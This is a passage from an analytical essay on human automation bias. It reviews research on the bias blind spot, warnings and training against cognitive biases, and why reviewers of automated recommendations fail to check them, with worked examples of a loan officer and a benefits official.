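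If people trust introspection too much, teaching them about its limits should shrink the blind spot. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. Other students read an unrelated article. All of them then rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates, in what they thought was a separate study. Students who had read about introspection showed no blind spot, while the others did.

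The lesson changed the students' self-ratings, but Pronin's chapter reports no test of whether they went on to make less biased judgements, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. Pronin calls the result promising and suggests that ordinary warnings often fail because people learn what a bias does but not that they wouldn't feel it happening. A briefing on automation bias could easily have the same gap if it describes omission and commission errors accurately but doesn't mention that following wrong advice feels the same as following right advice.

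### Who has a large blind spot, and what it costs them

Intelligent reviewers may be no better than others at seeing their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, studied classic cognitive biases in two studies and found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases.

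*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures the blind spot in individuals. People rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, using seven-point scales, and their score is the average difference between the two ratings. Among 661 American online workers, the average score was 1.48, and about 85% had a blind spot. In another sample, workers' scores were fairly stable when they answered again eight days later.

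The questionnaire results for ability were different. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer had slightly smaller blind spots (a correlation of −0.23), and scores on a broad test of decision-making were unrelated to the blind spot. Whatever the true relation with ability is, correlations of this size are of little use for predicting any one reviewer's blind spot.

Scopelliti's group also tested whether a large blind spot makes people harder to teach. About half of the 297 online workers in the study read a short text on the fundamental attribution error, which is attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation explains it better. Like a bias briefing, the text described the error, gave examples and suggested how to avoid it. The others read about an unrelated study. Everyone then answered nine questions likely to elicit the error.

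The lesson reduced errors by about 30% on average, which is close to the reduction in commission errors among Skitka's briefed students. The effect was statistically significant only for people with blind-spot scores below 2.55. If this sample resembled the earlier one, roughly one person in eight scored higher. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

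The coefficients of their statistical model suggest another explanation. For a person with blind-spot score *b*, the model predicts *e*^(1.81 − 0.15*b*) errors without the lesson. With the lesson, the prediction is *e*^1.24 for everyone, because the two terms in *b* cancel out. (The paper describes the scores as centred on their average, but the coefficients fit the reported threshold and the overall average of 4.17 errors only on the original scale.)

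| Blind-spot score | Predicted errors without the lesson (of 9) | Predicted errors with the lesson | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 2.55 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4% |

People with a large blind spot gained less from the lesson, but they also made fewer errors without it. On this bias, those who thought themselves less biased than the average American seem to have been partly right. After the lesson, they did about as well as everyone else. They may have ignored the lesson or had little left to learn from it, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Having a blind spot doesn't prevent people from benefiting from a short text, since most people have one and the text still worked on average.

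### From other biases to automation bias

Suppose a bank briefs Anna, a loan officer, on automation bias, explaining that loan officers over-rely on the software that recommends approving or refusing applications. She believes it because she has watched colleagues click through recommendations in seconds. When she thinks about her own week, she remembers opening files and meaning to be careful, and she can't recall ever deferring to the software. She decides that the briefing is correct and that her colleagues need it, and she goes on working as before.

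This is an inference from research on other biases. None of the biases in Pronin's surveys or Scopelliti's questionnaire involves a machine. The researchers who briefed students and pilots counted errors, but their published results don't show whether participants thought the briefing applied to them.

Several findings make the inference plausible. Anna can't remember an omission error, because she never learns about the problem that the software missed. Introspection can even falsely reassure people, as with the pilots who remembered a confirming sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. The AutoCAMS students who opened every contradicting reading and still followed the aid could truthfully have said they had checked. Professional training doesn't seem to protect people from similar mistakes about themselves. Pronin's chapter cites evidence that gifts from drug companies influence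 what doctors prescribe, although most doctors believe they are uniquely immune.

The blind spot may also be smaller for automation bias than for some other biases. Relying on an aid is less shameful than prejudice or vanity, and is often what the employer wants. The answers that Skitka's 80 students gave about off-loading responsibility suggest that some of them had a fair idea of how much they had relied on the aid. Where people find out about the aid's failures, over-reliance may resemble the planning fallacy, which people readily admit to. In AutoCAMS, for example, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Anna gets no such signal when a loan is wrongly refused, so a blind spot is more likely in her office than in a simulator.

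The blind spot might protect some people from commission errors. In another of Scopelliti's experiments, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects, saw another participant's guess for each and could then revise their own. People with a large blind spot moved their estimates 16% of the way toward the other person's guess, and people with a small one moved theirs 22%. If they treated software like a fellow participant, people with a large blind spot would follow less of its advice, whether right or wrong. But they may see other people as biased and a computer as objective, and then this result would not apply to software.

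Skitka's crew experiment is the closest there is to a direct test. The briefed students heard that *people* tend to over-rely on automated aids, a general statement that a listener can apply to everyone else, yet they made fewer commission errors. Either enough students applied the statement to themselves, or the order to verify, which was part of the same briefing, changed their behaviour whether or not they did.

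### Admitting the bias without checking more

Anna might instead admit that she over-relies on the software and still not open more files. This can happen with the planning fallacy, which people rate themselves as no less prone to than others. Pronin and colleagues remark, from their own missed deadlines, that admitting to it does not stop them from doing it again. Similarly, West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot are no better at avoiding biases. If this also holds for automation bias, persuading Anna that the briefing applies to her would change her answers on a questionnaire but not how many errors she catches.

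An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group of reviewers a bias briefing and another group the same briefing plus Pronin and Kugler's lesson on introspection. The researchers would ask all the reviewers to rate their own over-reliance and their colleagues', then log what they check and count the planted errors they catch. If self-exemption is what keeps people from checking, the reviewers who had the extra lesson should rate themselves less favourably and check more. If only their ratings change, something other than self-exemption is keeping them from checking.

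A third group could see records of their own behaviour, such as how often they accepted a recommendation without opening the file. Pronin's chapter describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which students who had to consider how long earlier work had taken them predicted more accurately when they would finish their current work. A log would similarly let Anna judge herself by the kind of evidence she already uses to judge her colleagues.

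## What debiasing experiments say about warnings and practice

A log of Anna's own decisions would give her personal feedback. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ranked feedback above warnings as a strategy for debiasing, which means trying to reduce a systematic error of judgement. His review, *Debiasing* (1982), covered attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. The table lists his four strategies, as given in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), with the closest instruction about automation bias for each.

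| Fischhoff's strategy | What a reviewer would learn | Closest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of the bias | People over-rely on automated advice | Bias briefing |
| Describe its direction | People miss what the aid misses and accept what it gets wrong | Bias briefing |
| Give personal feedback | Which wrong recommendations she accepted herself | Failure exposure, if trainees find out about their own errors |
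| Train at length, with feedback and coaching | How to avoid the errors, through repeated practice | No close match in the experiments on students and pilots |

An order to verify has no clear place on the ladder because it prescribes a behaviour without mentioning bias. It resembles the part of extended training that teaches people what to do, but it lacks the explanation and the practice. Failure exposure counts as feedback only if trainees discover what they did wrong, as they could in AutoCAMS, where exposure made students check the function they had seen fail.

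The whole ladder is also based on the assumption that the person, rather than the task, needs to change. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on Fischhoff's distinction between attributing a bias to the person, who then needs training or tools, and attributing it to the task.

Fischhoff's own experiments gave him little reason to expect much from warnings. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) ran eight experiments on confidence and found people almost uniformly overconfident, even after being warned that the tasks were difficult. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein concluded that few procedures had reduced overconfidence. They suspected that the successful ones had only suggested to people how to change their answers, without improving their sense of how much they knew.

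Such a suggestion can be enough to correct overconfidence. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of every answer, and gets 75% right, becomes well calibrated by saying 75% each time, even if she still can't tell which answers are wrong. A reviewer of automated advice has to decide about each recommendation separately, so becoming more doubtful in general helps her much less.

### What a reviewer needs to know to correct a bias

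According to the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994), to correct a biased judgement people must be aware that the bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) summarises their account in these terms.

Suppose Ben, a council official, reviews housing benefit applications with software that recommends approval or refusal. The software recommends refusing one tenant because her income is over the limit, but it has counted a one-off insurance payout as monthly income. The bank statement in her file shows the mistake. Ben has had a briefing on automation bias and is about to accept the recommendation.

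First, the official has to notice that the software is swaying him on this file. He learned in the briefing that this happens in general, but this refusal looks just like the correct ones he accepted earlier that day. He also has to want to correct the bias, and he does, because he is conscientious.

Ben did learn from the briefing that the bias is towards accepting too much. That would be useful if he were estimating quantities, since someone who knows she guesses too high can guess lower every time. But Ben's decision is yes or no, and leaning towards rejection helps only when the recommendation is wrong.

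Knowing how much he over-relies on the advice would not help Ben either, because he still would not know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose he reviews 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. He catches three of the wrong ones and needlessly rejects two of the right ones, so he accepts 95, of which seven are wrong. A supervisor then tells him that he has accepted seven wrong recommendations. If Ben reversed seven of the 95 at random, he would on average correct about half an error and create about six and a half new ones, raising his wrong decisions from 9 to about 15.

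Ben has control over his response when he has the bank statement, the time to read it and the knowledge that one-off payments don't count as monthly income. He can then work out the tenant's income himself and compare it with the automated advice, without having to estimate his own bias. Telling people to verify is therefore more practical than telling them to correct for over-reliance. If Ben can't open every file, he still has to choose which ones to open, and a briefing on bias doesn't help him choose.

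An experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives some support to the idea that independent knowledge protects people from bias. They had 116 students draw a supposedly random number, which was always 1,930, and later estimate how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the question, but not the estimates of those who said they knew more. The students rated their own knowledge, so other differences between them may have contributed.

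### Seven warnings about anchoring

Studies of warnings have had contradictory results. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a survey by Wilson and Brekke, who found that awareness of an unwanted influence eliminated its effect in some studies, while in others people corrected too little. Wilson and colleagues also point to experiments on priming, in which researchers expose people to a word or idea that affects a later judgement. People in these experiments who know where the influence came from often correct too much.

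Wilson and colleagues tested warnings directly using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. They asked 408 psychology students at the University of Virginia, all of whom had said they knew little about the matter, how many physicians the local phone book listed. One group only answered the question, while the other eight groups first copied an ID number slightly above 1,900 and compared it with the number of physicians.

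One of these eight groups received no warning. The other seven read that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and that they should avoid this. The warnings differed in the direction they described and in when the students read them. These are some of the averages:

| Group | Estimated number of physicians |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| Estimate made before any warning | 745 |
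| Warned, falsely, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Warned that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| The same, with the ID number named as a possible cause | 539 |
| The same specific warning, read after copying the ID number | 501 |

Every group that saw an ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that saw none. No warned group's estimates differed significantly from the unwarned group's, and Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful.

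The averages suggest that a correct warning may have removed nearly half of the effect. Students who read a warning that gave the correct direction before making the comparison estimated about 509 on average, which was 290 above the group with no ID number. Students who answered before reading any warning were 526 above that group. This is a rough estimate, because each group had only about 45 students and a few very high guesses can change the average a lot. The experiment showed that warnings do not *eliminate* anchoring, but it did not settle how far they reduce it. Students who read the warning after answering, and could then revise, lowered their estimates significantly, though not by enough to remove the effect.

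Students also tended to move their answers in the direction the warning suggested. Those who had read the false warning gave higher estimates than those who had read a correct one, and the difference was significant in a focused comparison. Fischhoff and his co-authors suspected that treatments for overconfidence had the same kind of effect.

The warnings affected students' beliefs about other people's susceptibility but had no detectable effect on their beliefs about their own. Students who said the ID number had not influenced them still gave an average answer of 365, well above 219. The bias blind spot thus appeared again, immediately after an explicit warning.

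In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. The prize did not detectably weaken anchoring. But students competing for it on the physician question rated themselves as less influenced than other people. They seem to have tried harder and taken their effort as a sign of success.

Warnings may work better when people come up with their own starting number. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argue that anchoring has more than one cause. For example, a person asked at what temperature vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water and deliberately adjust downwards, and a warning can make her adjust further. A number that someone else supplies influences judgment through a less deliberate process. Automated recommendations also come from outside, so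 warnings about them may help less.

The comparison with anchoring is limited, though, because a recommendation that is right nine times in ten deserves considerable weight. An ID number contains no information about physicians, so people should ideally ignore it completely.

### Games with feedback against instructional videos

Training with practice and feedback has a better record. In two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency, Morewedge and colleagues compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. They randomly assigned people recruited in Pittsburgh to one or the other and tested them before the training, immediately after it, and two or three months later. In all, 243 people completed the first laboratory session and 238 the second.

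The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes). The second covered anchoring, projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does) and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

The videos defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering alternative explanations. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that revealed their biases. After each of three levels, they received explanations, learned how biased their own decisions had been, and did practice problems with immediate feedback. The second game had the same structure and gave extra practice to players who answered badly.

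| | Reduction in bias at once | Reduction after two or three months |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% (*d* = 1.68) | 35% (*d* = 1.11) |
| First experiment, video | 19% (*d* = 0.69) | 20% (*d* = 0.66) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% (*d* = 1.74) | 24% (*d* = 1.16) |
| Second experiment, video | 26% (*d* = 1.75) | 19% (*d* = 1.07) |

These values of *d* describe changes within the same people, so they can't be compared with the 0.75 from Skitka's experiment, which compared separate groups. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. The researchers did rotate the versions of the test, so the improvement could not be due to a later version being easier.

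Random assignment makes the comparison between the game and the video more reliable. In the first experiment, the game reduced bias more than the video, both immediately and two months later. In the second, the game was clearly better immediately afterward, but three months later the difference was just short of statistical significance. The game and the video did equally well on anchoring.

The video results are the most relevant to anyone planning a bias briefing, because the videos resemble one. They described each bias and explained how to avoid it, without giving feedback, and bias was still about a fifth lower months later. If the videos caused even half of that reduction, the lower part of Fischhoff's ladder is more useful than the early research suggested. The advice may explain why the results differed from Wilson's, whose warnings told students to avoid anchoring but not how.

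The video taught people more about biases than the game did, but the game reduced their biases more. Morewedge's group tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average score rose from 35 to 69 with the video and from 36 to 59 with the game. An employer who chose between them with a quiz straight after the training would have picked the training that reduced bias less.

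Daniel Kahneman, who spent decades studying these biases, had a similar experience. In a passage quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, he writes that his intuitive thinking remained as prone to overconfidence and the planning fallacy as before. He says he improved only at recognising situations where errors are likely, and made more progress with other people's errors than with his own.

One objection to Morewedge's results is that the tests measured the biases that the training had just covered. The researchers could partly answer this because they tested six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game taught. Two months later, players had improved on the untaught forms (*d* = 0.65) as well as the taught ones (*d* = 0.24). But the players knew they were being tested, and may have applied lessons that they would forget at work. Members of the research team had also helped to make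 the games, although independent analysts confirmed the results.

### A decision that students did not know was a test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) therefore tested whether training worked when nothing reminded people of it. Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up for sessions of the first game, which the school offered as a way to improve their managerial decisions. In one of their ordinary courses, they also solved a business case that was not on the syllabus. Some had played the game by then and others had not. The researchers analysed data from 290 students who were sure they did not know the case.

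In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The prize money favoured racing if engine failure was unlikely. A graph of past failures at different temperatures looked inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students' task resembles reviewing automated advice in that there is already a plausible option, and finding the evidence against it takes an extra step.

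Racing was the wrong choice in this case, and 58.8% of the 182 trained students still made it, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. According to the paper, trained students were 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but its own percentages give a reduction of about 19%.

Sellier and colleagues found no significant fading of the training's effect. Of the students who had trained no more than 11 days earlier, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. But the second group had only 57 students, and the nine-point gap between them and the untrained students could easily be chance, so it remains uncertain how long the effect lasts.

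The researchers did not randomise whether students trained before or after the case, so more motivated or capable students may have trained earlier. Trained students did score higher on a short test of whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. Sellier and colleagues reply that the effect remained after they adjusted for this test, grades and admission scores. They also compared students who played the game within a day of the case, before or after, because these students should have been more alike. In this group, 18 of 36 trained students (50%) chose to race, against 12 of 14 untrained students (85.7%). This comparison reduces the concern about selection, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

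A more serious possibility is that the training made students more cautious in general. Withdrawing was both the safe choice and the right one, and the training lowered students' confidence in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues report that the effect of training remained statistically significant, though barely (*p* = 0.047), when they controlled for confidence. But confidence is an imperfect measure of caution, and no student faced a second case in which racing was right. Similarly, a trained reviewer might reject more wrong advice only because she rejects more advice overall.

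The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained ones (1.45 against 2.07 on average), but not significantly more against it (1.23 against 1.08), and they paid no more attention to temperature. They seem to have argued less one-sidedly without finding more evidence against racing. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have composed these reasons after deciding. Still, if the training mainly changes how people argue, it may do little for a reviewer who accepts automated advice without opening the file.

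The students were 28 years old on average and had about five years of work experience, so they were closer to professionals than most participants in this research. But they made one unfamiliar decision, whereas a reviewer handles hundreds of similar ones and has settled habits. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied repeated decisions in forecasting tournaments. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, they found that brief training and practice both contributed to the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts, and they think more intensive training could achieve more. Unlike many reviewers, forecasters eventually learn whether they were right.

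### Teaching doctors about cognitive bias

Trials in medicine have been less encouraging, and have found that teaching about cognitive bias has little effect on diagnosis. Sherbino and colleagues, for example, found this when they taught medical students strategies for catching their own biases.

Wilson and Brekke's conditions suggest one reason. A course can teach doctors that they sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early. But a doctor who has settled on pneumonia too early must realise it, and then think of the disease the patient really has. The second step takes medical knowledge, which a course on bias doesn't supply.

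Expertise has not protected doctors from other biases either. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which physicians changed their preference between treatments when the same results appeared as survival rates instead of death rates. Patients without medical training did the same.

The medical results do not rule out a modest benefit. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20% of cases and teaching reduces these errors by 19%, as much as the game reduced wrong choices among the business students. The error rate would fall to about 16%. A trial would need roughly 1,700 diagnoses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and more if each doctor contributed several diagnoses. A much smaller trial could easily find "little effect" even if the teaching helped that much.

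Such teaching may lack feedback. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whereas a doctor may never hear that another hospital changed the diagnosis. Trainers could supply feedback by giving doctors practice cases with known errors in the automated advice, then showing each doctor which errors she accepted and what in the file contradicted them.

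## Why knowing about the error does not make people check

Anna, the loan officer, could accept everything she heard in a briefing, including that it applies to her, and still agree with the next recommendation without opening the file. The bias blind spot would not explain her failure to check. Her attention may be elsewhere, checking may take more time or effort than it seems to be worth, or she may feel that the decision is no longer hers. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, some much more directly than others.

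### When both sources are in plain view

In Skitka's three written studies, students saw a computer's advice next to gauge readings that contradicted it, and showed no general preference for the computer. In the airplane study, they chose which of two engines to shut down. For each choice, Skitka told them how often the computer was right and how often the gauges were right, each 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. The nearest airport was either close or far away, making 18 choices in all, but the distance made no difference. Most students followed the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but no more than chance could explain.

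On Skitka's scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka takes this to mean that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. But students may have shown a preference only when the two sources were equally reliable, as they were in 6 of the 18 choices. A student who otherwise followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer in every tie, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for a score of +0.33. Choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

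The results of the car and nuclear studies are less clear, although their average scores were close to zero (−0.01 and 0.04). In the car study, 69 students had to decide whether to stop because of a possible loss of oil pressure, and in the nuclear study, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. For half of the students the computer reported the fault and the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse, so only one source indicated a need to act.

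Students took reliability into account, but they also favoured whichever source called for action. In the nuclear study, the averages imply that they shut the reactor down in about 68% of choices when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated it. In the car study, the test statistic implies that they stopped in roughly 60% of choices, whichever source called for stopping. This preference was strong enough to affect most choices in which one source was more reliable than the other.

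Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may have been sensible. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show normal readings. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, and the two sources err independently, it is now 31%. Few people would keep a reactor running at those odds to avoid cutting a town's power for a few hours. The students' choices fit this reading, since they favoured a shutdown more strongly when overheating could release radioactivity, and favoured stopping the car only when the neighbourhood was safe.

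A preference for action could also explain some of the commission errors in the flight simulator. The aid always told students to press a button, but the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. Some wrong directives named the wrong button for a real event that did require action, but Skitka does not report errors separately for these. If students followed directives partly because pressing a button seemed harmless, a briefing about over-reliance on computers would not address that reason.

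### Looking without taking in

Skitka's conclusion that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges goes slightly beyond her evidence. Before students in the written studies chose, she checked that each of them could state what the computer and the gauges recommended. This ruled out both overlooking the contrary reading and looking at it without taking it in, so the results can't show which of the two happened in the simulator.

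In AutoCAMS, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking at. They cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display of the automation's mode and still made errors about it.

Another experiment they describe is further evidence against the idea that people err only because they fail to search. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that identified whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but fewer when it was wrong. They tended to follow the wrong advice even though it contradicted the feel of the aircraft, which a pilot does not have to search for. A pilot may fail to notice that sensation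 under pressure, or may notice it but trust the aid more, and these two errors call for different remedies.

Philosophers also disagree about the causes of automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss a cognitive heuristic account and an overtrust account. If Anna relies on a mental shortcut, she needs something to make her look at the file, but if she trusts the software too much, she may open the file and still explain away what she finds.

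Failure to look is still the better explanation for most of the errors in Skitka's study, because the gauges were always accurate and a glance at them would have shown participants that the automation was wrong.

### Wrong advice gives a cue, silence gives none

If attention is the main problem, a briefing should help more with wrong advice than with missing advice. This is an inference from how the tasks work, and Skitka did not test it separately.

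When the aid gives wrong advice, a briefed student sees a message, which she can treat as a signal to check. It also shows her where to look, since she only needs to check the gauge it mentions. When the aid misses an event, no message appears, so she has to remember the briefing without a reminder. She also has to watch all four gauges and the map, because she does not know where the problem will be.

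The two tasks required very different amounts of checking in the 80-student study. Its eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in all, and the aid issued 94 directives, six of them wrong. A student could catch all six with 94 brief checks. A gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds, so to be sure of catching unannounced gauge events, she would have had to scan the gauges about 400 times while steering with the joystick.

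The crew experiment's result fits this account, since the bias briefing detectably reduced only commission errors. But crews made fewer omission errors to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and a moderate reduction could have gone undetected.

The results for the prompt in the same experiment count against the account. The word "Verify" appeared with every directive, just when students needed to check, but it made no detectable difference. Perhaps the directive was already a sufficient cue, and students needed a reason to act on it, which the briefing provided. The aid's silence would then be harder to deal with because it gives even a well-motivated student no cue to check. Even so, the AutoCAMS students who had seen the aid miss faults in training learned to watch more closely while it was silent.

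### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki question whether people who rarely check a reliable aid are making a mistake. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argue that researchers can call someone complacent only by comparing them with an ideal monitor, who checks each source as often as its failures justify. Someone with several things to watch should rarely check the one that almost never fails. Even an ideal monitor will miss some failures because they happen between checks, so a missed failure does not show that the person was careless.

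Suppose that Anna's software errs in 6 of 100 cases, and that she catches 80% of the errors in the files she opens. If errors are equally likely in every file, each check catches 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 errors on average. She therefore catches an average of 1.4 of the six errors with 30 checks and 2.4 with 50, or one more error for about every 21 additional checks. The table shows how this changes as the software improves, if a check takes three minutes.

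| Software's error rate | Additional errors caught by 20 more checks | Checks for each error caught | Working time for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 0.96 | 21 | about 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 125 | about 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 | 1,250 | about 62 hours |

In general, let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, *s* the share of errors that a check catches, *H* the harm that catching one error prevents, and *k* the cost of a check. A check pays if

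*p* × *s* × *H* > *k*

For checking to be worthwhile, catching an error has to be worth more than an hour of Anna's time at the highest error rate in the table, and more than a week and a half of full-time work at the lowest. A week and a half might be too long to spend catching an error on a small loan, but it would be well worth spending in a hospital to catch a lethal prescription.

The downside of checking, *k*, includes both the time it takes and the good advice that a person who checks will sometimes overrule. Suppose Anna wrongly rejects 1% of the correct recommendations she checks. At the highest error rate, she rejects one correct recommendation for every five errors she catches. When only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, she rejects about 12 correct ones for every error she catches.

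A briefing on automation bias changes none of the four quantities in the condition. Anna may learn that people over-rely on software, but the software is no less accurate than before and opening a file takes just as long. If she was already checking as often as the condition justifies, she has no reason to check more. An employer who has not worked out *p* or *H* cannot tell whether she is over-relying on the software or using her time well.

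Parasuraman and Manzey reply in their 2010 review that experimenters have since compared people's checking with a proper standard and found that it falls short. They rely on AutoCAMS experiments, in which researchers could compare the readings a student opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. This answers Moray and Inagaki's complaint that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures alone. But defining a complete check does not show that one was worth the effort every time. Students who left out a reading broke the instruction to cross-check, but their choice may still have been reasonable.

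*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to a direct test. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, and people with constantly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary. That contradicts the idea that they looked away for good reason, but the result depends on the penalties in the model. Reliability can stop mattering when the penalty for looking is so small compared with the penalty for missing a failure that even a rare failure justifies a look. Reliability would still matter for Anna, who needs three minutes to read a file.

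The argument that people skip checks to save effort also fits Skitka's experiments poorly. A student needed only a glance to check a directive, and about one directive in 16 was wrong. Students estimated the share at about 18%, so they should have expected one glance in five or six to expose an error. If students skipped checks to save their attention for the joystick, those with the aid should have steered better than those without. Skitka found no significant difference in steering, and the two groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort.

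Students in AutoCAMS checked less completely when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the needed readings when a diagnosis required two, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. Most of the shortfall on the hardest faults came from students whose aid carried out the repair itself. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Manzey's group suggests that these students had grown used to leaving actions to the aid, so this habit may have mattered more than the effort of the check. Overwork does not explain the skipped interventions, because these students reported the largest drop in workload and did better on one of their side tasks.

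### Who answers for the decision

The person who does a check is often not the one harmed by a missed error. Anna spends the three minutes checking, but the applicant is the one who loses the loan if an error gets through, and Anna may never hear about it. A check can therefore be worthwhile overall but not for her. Making her answer for the outcome would give her more reason to check.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with 181 people who were not pilots. In a flight simulation, participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not held accountable. Holding participants accountable for how fast they responded, or for how well they kept the moving target centred, did not reduce the bias.

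This is some of the best evidence that an intervention other than failure exposure can reduce automation bias, but it does not show that accountability itself made the difference. If accountability makes people more careful in general, all four kinds should have helped to some extent, but they helped only where the researchers had named a goal that required checking. Naming the goal may have been enough, since a student with a joystick, a map and four gauges has to guess which of them matters most. Accountability could also have worked by making people try harder, as a prize might. The groups that improved had accountability, a clear goal and extra motivation at the same time.

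To separate these two effects, researchers would need one group that is told accurate decisions matter most but does not have to justify its work, and another that must justify its work but is not told which aspect matters. Results from other tasks suggest that motivation alone does little. A bonus for the most accurate workers did not raise accuracy in Beck's annotation task, and the offer of a dinner for two did not detectably weaken anchoring in Wilson's experiment.

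The results with professionals are also less favourable. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in their 1998 study, it did not significantly affect performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this in analyses after the experiment, and they had not assigned pilots to feel accountable, so conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. Imposing accountability may also have added little because a captain is already responsible for the lives of everyone on board.

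Kupfer's hiring experiment is closer to office work, and its text about responsibility had no detectable effect on checking. But the text did not say that anyone would measure how many unsuitable applicants participants chose. Such a statement would have been more like the accountability for accuracy that worked with the students.

In the crew experiment, adding a second student made no detectable difference to the number of errors. Social loafing could have cancelled the benefit of having another person check, so the result does not settle whether people check less because they share responsibility.

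The accountability study also complicates Skitka's conclusion from the scenarios. She and her co-authors attribute commission errors partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that automated aids have better judgement. The students in the scenarios did not show that belief when they had a reliability figure for each source. Users without such figures may rely on a general impression that computers are more accurate than people.

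### What should work if each explanation is right

If people mainly fail to look, an employer should move the evidence to where they are already looking. Anna's screen could show the applicant's income from the bank statement next to the income the software used. The scenario studies suggest that people choose sensibly when they have both, but every student saw both, so the studies do not measure how much the display helped. For errors the software does not flag, a timetable could replace the missing cue. For example, a clerk might open five random unflagged claims at three o'clock each day. Skitka tested neither measure in the simulator.

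People who look at the evidence without taking it in need a task that they cannot complete without reading it. For example, Anna could type in the income from the file before she sees the recommendation. The AutoCAMS students had all the readings available but could skim them, because the simulation asked them only for a repair order. Manzey's group asked students what they had seen, but only after they had decided, so the questions revealed inattention too late to prevent it.

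If people skip checks because of the effort, they should check more when checks are quicker or better targeted. If Anna knows that errors are three times as common among self-employed applicants, and checks those files first, she needs about 7 checks to catch each error instead of 21. In the AutoCAMS experiment, students left out fewer steps when a check was short, which supports the prediction about quicker checks, although the faults with short checks were also simpler. Beck's experiment varied the effort of *correcting* the AI, not the effort of checking it. Neither experiment shows how many more errors people would catch if checking took less effort.

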